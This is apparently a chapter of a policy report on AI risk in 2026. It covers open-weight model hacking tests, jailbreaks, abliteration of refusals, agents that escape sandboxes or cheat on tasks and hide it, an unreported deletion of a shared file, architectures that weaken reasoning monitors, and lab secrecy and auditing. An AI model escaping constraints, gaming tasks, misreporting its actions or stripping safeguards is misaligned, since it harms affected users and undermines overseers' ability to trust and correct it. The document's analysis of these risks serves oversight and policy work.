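Chinese models were less worrying in 2025 because they were less capable. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released that November, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It was the most capable Chinese model yet, but it trailed the leading American models and was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI had tested earlier.

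By mid-2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had judged the model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as a criminal might. It sent GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals). GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that were not openly malicious but involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It refused none of these. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones.

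The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a harsher result from a test by the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on malicious wording than on how dangerous the work is. CAISI also notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own on hacking skills, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which text planted in an email or document takes over an agent. That looks careless, although Z.ai may have run tests that it did not publish.

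#### From K3 to K3.1 Pro

AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. K3 scored 32%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

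The two institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows only that K3 could break into small, poorly protected systems once someone had given it a way in.

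K3.1 Pro was much closer to the frontier. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI tested K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, with defences that included live antivirus software and patched machines. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any requests, so AISI did not need to jailbreak it.

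In June, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests, though ten attempts are too few to rank the two. This is the strongest evidence so far that followers release capabilities the leaders think they should restrict. It doesn't show how much copying contributed, because Moonshot also did a great deal of its own training.

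The skills are useful outside simulations too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish these fixes before the update reaches users, and each fix reveals the flaw it repairs. An attacker would need only one click from the victim.

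#### Cheating

Carelessness can also show in how a model behaves when nobody wants it to do harm. In August, K3 escaped a restricted test environment to look up the answers online. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that K3 did not then try to hack anything, unlike the American agents that had escaped shortly before. In July, AISI had tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

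The security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

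| Closed American model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Open models from Moonshot, Z.ai and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among those that cheated most often, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more. The rates for Google's three models range from 8% to 63%, so a model's developer or country of origin tells us only a little about how often it cheats.

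The answer therefore depends on which danger is considered. The Chinese models in these tests have much weaker protection against misuse than Anthropic's, which in the earlier worked example would make b, the risk from a follower's system, larger than a, the risk from the leader's. Cheating matters more for keeping control of AI agents, and on that measure Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do much better than all the others, including those from other American companies. A policy that holds back Chinese followers therefore wouldn't reduce the risk from an American model such as Grok.

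### What Moonshot took out of K3.1 Pro

Moonshot did take one unusual precaution. It removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training and said so at launch, amid growing fears that AI would speed up hacking, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of attacks on real software flaws:

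| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the model's score on this test by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over K3, and put it below DeepSeek's rival open model. A company that cared only about its scores would not have made them, so Moonshot was not simply careless.

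But the precaution achieved little. K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, and AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 came after the cuts. One likely reason is that programming and hacking skills overlap. Another is that K3.1 Pro starts from K3, so Moonshot could remove attack material only from the training it added, and what K3 had already learned stayed in the weights.

An open-weight developer also gives up more for this kind of safety than a closed lab does. Anthropic can build a model with strong hacking skills, sell a restricted version to the public and give the full version to people who defend hospitals and banks. Moonshot can't choose who uses its weights, so to keep a skill from criminals it has to keep it from defenders too, and its rivals may not withhold that skill.

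### Why nobody can take a release back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. They can also remove its trained refusals, either by training it further or by abliteration, which needs no training. In abliteration, the user compares the model's internal signals on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and the user edits the weights so that the model can't produce signals in that direction. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse the model, because they cover only misuse through prompts.

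Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot get them back. In June the US government's actions made two leading American models unavailable worldwide, which no government could do to K3. Moonshot could publish a corrected version and enforce its licence against large hosting companies, but neither would stop a criminal from using a copy of the old version.

K3's size gives some protection for now. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes and needs many specialised chips, so most people will use it through a hosting company, which could watch for misuse. But a well-funded group could rent machines and run the model itself, and the protection weakens as smaller models improve.

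The time between a model's launch and the release of its weights is therefore valuable. For K3, this gap was planned to last eleven days. AISI and CAISI published their results four days before it was due to end, although K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. For K3.1 Pro, the gap was twelve days, and news of AISI's comparison of the model with Mythos 5 came on 8 December, more than a month after the weights were released. If Moonshot had waited two or three months, AISI could have finished before the release. Moonshot would have lost some goodwill among developers but few sales, because customers could already use the model through its own service.

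### Who would hold power if copying stopped

Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models. If nobody could copy their models or offer an open alternative, those companies would decide what advanced AI costs, who may use it and for what purposes, and what outsiders may examine. Governments that can give the companies orders, chiefly the US government, would share that power.

Open-weight models affect frontier labs most visibly through prices. According to Interconnects, the cost of a task falls enormously once an open model with a permissive licence can do it, but many customers still pay for the best closed model because it keeps making more valuable tasks possible. Open models thus limit what labs can charge for abilities that are a few months old, but not for the newest ones. Businesses around the world were already questioning Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices when K3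 came out, according to Fortune (2026). Fedasiuk reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price.

Open-weight models also let customers refuse bad terms. A hospital that runs K3.1 Pro on its own machines keeps its model when a lab changes its rules or a government blocks a service. A researcher who runs into Anthropic's limit on frontier development can switch to an open model. These alternatives matter even to people who never use them, because a lab has more reason to listen to customers it could lose.

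Independent safety research depends on open weights too. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking for permission. To measure the full capabilities of closed American models, it used versions that the public can't get, with some of the safeguards switched off. Outsiders can read an open model's reasoning, alter its training and study its internals, and the developer can't block what they publish. Many of the experiments on distillation and hidden reasoning in earlier sections used open-weight models for this reason.

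Some safety researchers rank concentrated control of AI among its main dangers, alongside accidents and misuse. People who seize or abuse power have always needed many others to carry out their orders, and soldiers, officials and engineers sometimes refuse. A company or government whose AI could do their work would need far fewer people. Better safety techniques don't solve this problem and could make it worse, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner would also obey an owner who abuses power. Developers could also train a model to have a hidden loyalty, and outsiders would struggle to detect it without the weights. Concentrated control could be as hard to reverse as an open release, because the people who held it could use their power to keep it.

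Sokhansanj argues that lawful distillation, one way of copying a model, helps prevent a few companies with outsized computing power and large amounts of user data from controlling AI.

The argument is strong against a ban on open weights, but weaker against measures that only make copying harder. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not end it. American open models would also remain. If every Chinese one had vanished on 3 December, the best remaining open-weight model would have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three. American companies have reasons to keep making them. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a start-up that released its first open-weight model in October, and that Nvidia gains when more people run models on its chips. With a six-month lag, customers would face higher prices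 and have less bargaining power, but they would still have alternatives to the four closed providers.

Open weights also let more people use AI without giving them the ability to build the next model. The few companies that release strong open models could stop whenever it suited them.

### Whether a few firms are easier to regulate

The usual reply is that a few visible companies are easier to regulate. Officials can inspect four labs, require the same tests of each and order a dangerous model off the market. They could also make all four slow down, which removed most of the danger in Gan's model. They can't do any of this with thousands of anonymous users who have their own copies. An open release also weakens the rules for other labs, which can reasonably object to restricting a capability that anyone can download.

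This is right if regulators have to control the users of open models. But the developers of near-frontier open models are few and visible, and a rule that applied before release, such as a waiting period with independent tests, would have to cover only those companies. The most important ones are in China, however, where American and British officials can only ask for access.

Even if four companies are easy to regulate, a government that relies on them for its economic growth and its military may also be reluctant to restrain them, and they will have plenty of money to lobby with. If the government does take firm control of them, it will hold the concentrated power that people were worried about.

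The reply seems strongest for skills that would let one person do enormous harm, such as making a biological weapon. A monopoly on those skills does less damage than giving them to everyone, and competition among users doesn't make them safer. For general abilities such as writing, translation and ordinary programming, few users could do that much harm, and the benefits of competition are large. Hacking is a hard case because defenders need it too, and Moonshot's experience suggests that a developer can't easily separate it from programming. Delaying the release of hacking skills until defenders have had time to use them may be more realistic than keeping them closed for good.

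### China's draft export controls

Beijing may soon have the power to delay releases of Chinese models. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. K3 was public by then, so the controls should not affect it. A new open release that contained a listed technology would need a licence, which companies could get through a simplified procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

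The draft would give Chinese officials a say before a developer releases a model's weights, which nobody can undo. The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, and officials could refuse a licence until a developer had tested its model for dangerous skills. They could equally use licences to keep the best models in China for commercial or military reasons. Foreign customers would then lose much of their bargaining power, and foreign researchers would lose the strongest models they can study freely.

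The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese developer that found licensing slow could keep its weights private and sell access instead, as the American labs do. It would keep more of the returns from its research and could filter use and close accounts. Its models would be safer against misuse only if it used these controls, and outsiders would find that harder to check.

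## Trade secrecy and outside scrutiny of safety

When a lab keeps its weights private, outsiders can study its models only as far as the lab allows. They also depend on information from its staff, who know its trade secrets. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about whether contacts with outsiders were the reason.

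### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR to investigate after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that their work with the evaluator, METR, was part of the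 problem. Yet Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune.

Each of the three has described the reason OpenAI gave them:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
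| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

The *Wall Street Journal* later reported another possible reason. According to Free Press Journal's summary of the story, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The investigation began after a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not approved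 Signal, but its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals. The three deny leaking to the publication that ran the September article and say that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI has published no evidence that any of them passed on a secret, and they have published none that OpenAI punished them for raising concerns. METR declined to comment. Both accounts could be partly true. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, but he could still have told METR more than OpenAI allowed. OpenAI can't easily prove its case in public, because describing a trade secret would reveal it, but it could show the evidence in confidence to someone independent.

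In a joint letter, the three warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have this effect whatever OpenAI's motive was, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke may decide it is safest to avoid outside evaluators. They also raised the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far, since OpenAI invited METR and three other groups to work inside the company in November.

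### Confidentiality in published reports, contracts and law

Most confidentiality never causes a public dispute. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of the risk report it published in February 2026. Readers of a redacted report have to trust the company on any conclusion that depends on the missing passages.

The main transparency rules let developers withhold trade secrets. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on new models, but they may remove what they need to protect trade secrets, their own security, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. However, the company decides what counts as a trade secret, and the state doesn't automatically see the missing text.

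The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the regulator more safety information than the public. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions only where national security law requires them. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

Companies redact some passages to keep them from competitors and others to keep them from attackers. A description of how a lab guards its model weights, for instance, is more useful to an attacker than to a competitor. Both kinds of redaction look the same, so California's requirement that companies give a reason for redactions helps readers tell them apart.

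Contracts also restrict the people who could reveal what labs don't publish. Outside evaluators usually have to agree to keep what they see confidential, and lab employees sign similar agreements. OpenAI once also told departing staff that they would lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to disparage the company. After a public outcry in 2024, it said that it would not take anyone's shares or enforce the promise. Such a promise protects a company's reputation, but the criticism it prevents would give rivals no useful information.

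### Toner's list, item by item

Labs often have less to lose from openness than these exceptions suggest. Toner told the Senate that labs could disclose most of the information of greatest public interest without damaging their competitiveness, if they did so appropriately. Her list includes the results of risk tests, the behaviour labs train their models to show, safety cases and how labs use AI in their own research. She treats the details of how labs build their models, such as architecture, training recipes and datasets, as more sensitive.

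#### Risk test results

Her argument holds well for a model that is already on sale. If a lab reports how often its model can break into a defended network, a rival learns roughly how capable the model is, but it could also learn that by buying access. The lab can leave out the prompts that produced dangerous answers and still report how dangerous those answers were.

The case for disclosing results is weaker for models that a lab has not released, because rivals can learn from them how far ahead the lab is and perhaps what it will launch next. But outsiders also need early warning most about these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it can help rivals agree to slow down.

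#### The behaviour models are trained towards

Trade secrecy and outside scrutiny hardly conflict over the documents in which a lab describes how its models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs. A competitor could easily copy the text, but it would still have to do the harder work of training a model to follow it.

Outsiders may also want to know whether the training matches the document. A lab can write that its model should be honest and then accidentally reward it for pleasing whoever grades its answers. To check for this, someone has to look at the rewards and the training data, which are part of the recipe. Toner's separation therefore applies to the stated goal but not to the evidence that the lab is training towards it.

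#### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's argument that its precautions are sufficient. Toner wants labs to publish at least a high-level version, perhaps without the most sensitive details. But the argument may depend on those details.

Suppose a lab argues that its model could not secretly plan to copy itself out of the company, because the model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks and the lab monitors what it writes. The lab can publish this argument without harm. But to check it, a reader would need to know how much the model can work out without writing, which may depend on an unpublished design. In that case, readers would learn what the lab believes, but somebody else would have to establish whether it is true.

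#### AI in the lab's own research

METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times is a good test of Toner's argument. The figure was very useful to outsiders. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the estimate raised concern about how close labs are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and led some people to call for new regulation.

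A competitor gains much less from the figure. It shows that AI can speed up research a great deal, which may encourage others to try harder, but not how Anthropic divides the work between people and models. A lab could publish such a figure every few months and still keep its working methods secret.

#### Training recipes and architecture

Overseers usually don't need to know a model's training recipe, or need only one fact about it. For example, people who rely on a model's reasoning traces need to know whether the lab penalised the model for what it wrote in them, because such penalties can make the traces misleading. The lab can answer yes or no without revealing much else.

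Toner's separation fails most clearly for architecture. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how technical changes to Astra, including "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", would affect oversight of its agents. A model with recurrent depth passes its internal signals through some of the same layers several times before it produces the next token. It can therefore do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

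Toner herself says that a valuable secret about methods may fit in a single sentence. One such secret could be that a leading lab gets better results from such a design, since this tells rivals where to look. Safety researchers would learn from the same sentence that one of their best ways of monitoring models may be about to get worse. If the *Journal*'s account is right, OpenAI was investigating a leak of this kind of information. OpenAI could have had a sound commercial reason to protect it, and the researchers could also have had a sound safety reason to think that outsiders should know.

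A lab can solve part of the problem by publishing the effects of a design without publishing the design itself. For example, OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor, and it could also report how many problems its monitors miss. Outsiders would still not know the cause, or whether the next model would be worse, unless someone independent saw the design.

### The public, the government and auditors

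Public disclosure lets anyone, including critics, check a lab's claims, but rivals can read it too. Letting rivals see most of the items on Toner's list does little harm, so labs should normally publish them.

Labs have a great deal of control over what they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, goes further and argues that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, which is slightly too strong, because victims can speak and outsiders sometimes investigate. For instance, researchers investigating the hijacking of a German website suggested that OpenAI had known about it by June. But the lab has the most detailed records. On 2 September, Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested after the summer's hacking incidents.

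Disclosure to government suits information that could help an attacker, such as the results of tests on hacking or biological weapons. A letter from one member of Congress can't force a lab to answer, but Toner points to the Defense Production Act, which the government could use to require companies to share information through secure channels. But officials may want the same models for military use and may prefer to keep bad news to themselves.

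Labs can reply that every extra copy of a secret is another chance to steal it. Toner answers that the secret is already at risk inside the company, so the added risk from a new copy is what matters. A copy on a public website would add a lot of risk, but one on a classified government network might add very little, since most labs do not yet claim they can keep out leading intelligence agencies.

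Auditors are most useful when safety information is also a trade secret. An auditor can work inside the lab under a confidentiality agreement, study the secret and publish only the conclusion. For Astra, an auditor could learn how the design works, test how much reasoning the monitors miss and report the result without describing the architecture. The public would then have to trust the auditor's findings rather than the lab's own claims.

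### The terms that OpenAI's assessors accepted

How much anyone can trust an auditor depends on who controls its access and its report. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors.

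The non-profit Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can read raw reasoning traces, records of past training runs and safety cases, and will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends.

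OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second category is much broader than trade secrets, since almost any embarrassing information inside a company is non-public. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public won't see the test results that overlap most with trade secrets. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, which is a real safeguard, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

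Transluce did keep the right to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for its team of six, who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or controls. Apollo will also study whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable, so it may answer the question about Astra's design. Every auditor should have this right, because it gives rivals nothing to copy and helps readers judge how far to trust an audit.

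Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

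OpenAI has a better reason to withhold Slack messages than to restrict conversations. The 2023 intruder found OpenAI's methods in such channels, and an assessor who could search every message would see many secrets unrelated to safety. But assessors could also learn from the messages what worried employees before anyone prepared a report. OpenAI could let assessors search the relevant channels on its own devices, without taking copies.

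Timing also affects what the public learns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for flaws that an attacker could use. In a three-week pilot over the summer, METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI told METR it had patched those that affected its current systems, but METR had not checked this. Security researchers commonly give a software company a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publish the flaw even if the company has not fixed it. A similar deadline would stop a lab from delaying publication indefinitely by citing repairs, and the assessor could use the time to test the repairs.

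### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the six companies will choose auditors before those standards exist.

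OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this plausible but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners. If the programme meets the Accord's requirements, a company can satisfy them while deciding what its auditors see and asking them to remove non-public information from their reports.

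The January standards could improve on this without exposing trade secrets. They could limit redactions to actual trade secrets and security details, and let a separate body settle disputes about what qualifies. Auditors could send their full findings to a government agency such as CAISI. A lab that objected to these terms would have to explain how they could help a competitor.

### Protection for whistleblowers

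Auditors can easily miss a problem that nobody tells them about. An employee may know that a test was badly designed or that managers ignored a warning. As Toner told the Senate, existing whistleblower laws focus on outright illegal activity, and much of what could go wrong at an AI lab is legal.

Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who thinks a new architecture is dangerous, but knows of no law it breaks, can't rely on this protection.

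The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would narrow the gap. It would bar companies from retaliating against staff who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Employees fired for reporting could complain to the Labor Department, later go to court, and win reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights. Congress had not passed the bill by April 2026, when Toner urged it to do so. California's SB 53 already gives some protection, mainly to employees who assess or manage the most serious risks.

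Neither measure would clearly have helped the three researchers with their outside contacts. As introduced, the federal bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company with the authority to act. California's list is similar. Neither list covers METR or Greenblatt, so even an employee with a serious safety concern could lose their job for discussing a secret design with them.

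A short list makes sense because, if the law protected disclosure to anyone who works on safety, an employee could give a design to a future employer and claim it was a warning. Congress could avoid this by adding to the list only auditors that have signed confidentiality agreements with the lab and work for none of its competitors. An employee could then tell an auditor what to look for without revealing the secret to anyone who hadn't already agreed to keep it.

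## Sharing safety techniques, by choice or by law

An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement may learn how one lab makes its models safer but can't pass the method on. Other developers get it only if the lab publishes it, exchanges it privately or is required to hand it over. In the worked example earlier, protection from copying did the most good when the leader still shared its safety techniques. But before a technique can be shared, somebody has to fund its development, and labs have reasons to spend too little on that.

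### Why labs may underfund safety research

Safety research is easy to underfund because a lab has to pay for it early, the cost doesn't fall when the lab has fewer customers, and rivals can easily adopt the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, explains that competition adds to the problem because each lab sells less when more labs divide the market, and so gains less from an improvement it has to pay for in full.

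As a made-up example, suppose a new technique would cost $50 million to develop and would save each of five labs $20 million in accidents and lawsuits. Together the labs would save $100 million, so the research is worth doing, but no lab on its own would spend $50 million to save $20 million.

Labs pay for safety research that makes their products better. A lab that stopped its models from inventing facts, for example, could sell them to banks that are now reluctant to buy them. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings in few customers, so labs are likely to neglect it, according to the paper. It cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests that they saw catastrophic risks as the most neglected. But the survey only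 records opinions, so it doesn't show how much spending would be right.

Labs also gain when their rivals are safer. A disaster at one lab could turn lawmakers and the public against all of them, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned them against nuclear power. Suppose each rival's adoption of the technique is worth another $5 million to the lab that developed it, because it makes such a disaster less likely. Sharing with all four rivals would raise the lab's gain from $20 million to $40 million, which still doesn't cover the cost. The lab would fund the research alone only if each rival's adoption were worth more than $7.5 million.

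A lab's interest in safer rivals is therefore a good reason to share a technique it already has, but not enough reason on its own to develop one. A shared reputation can also encourage carelessness, because a lab that takes few precautions still benefits from the trust that other labs have earned.

### What labs share already

#### Published methods

Labs have published some of their most important techniques. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described in 2017. They showed people pairs of short video clips, for example of a simulated robot, and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. They trained a separate model to predict these choices and rewarded the robot for behaviour that this model rated highly. This let people teach a system behaviour they could recognise but couldn't easily define.

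| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish the method |
| January 2022 | OpenAI announces language models trained with it to follow instructions |
| April 2022 | Anthropic describes an assistant trained with it |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which also relies on it |
| December 2022 | Anthropic publishes Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles and replaces much of the human feedback |
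| July 2023 | Meta releases the weights of Llama 2, whose chat version it trained with RLHF |

OpenAI followed in December 2024 with a paper on deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. RLHF and its descendants remain central to frontier models, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*.

Labs shared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without any law requiring it. It spread within about six years, partly because it made chatbots more useful as well as less harmful, which gave rivals a commercial reason to adopt it. A technique that only prevented rare disasters would probably spread more slowly.

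#### Tools, tests and private exchanges

Some companies also share finished tools. Meta has released Llama Guard, a model that checks users' prompts to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others formed the Open Secure AI Alliance and promised to build and share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

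Labs have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. A lab can find flaws that its rival's tests missed, and the rival learns what the other lab looks for. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

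Much of the private exchange goes through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about three subjects:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as groups that try to break into or manipulate models
- dangerous capabilities, such as skills in hacking or weapon design

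The agreement lets members use the information only for safety or security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. For example, a member may use a jailbreak from another lab to generate training data that fixes the same weakness in its own model. This kind of rule makes it easier for a lab to share information that a rival could otherwise use to improve its products.

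In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that it has used the agreement to develop datasets for testing models. But it doesn't say how much safer any model became. The agreement mostly covers warnings about problems, so a lab that learns of a jailbreak still has to work out how to stop it.

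*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, suggests that a lab's lawyers and press staff might let it share research on catastrophic risks privately with other labs, even if they wouldn't let it publish that research. The comment adds that the full agreement between the Forum's members isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce it.

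### How antitrust law discourages cooperation

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. American courts judge most of them by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but they treat some, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. A lab that publishes a safety technique on its own has made no agreement, so it takes little legal risk. The risk grows when researchers from several labs discuss what they should all do. It is greatest when labs agree to delay a model, which can look like an agreement to limit output.

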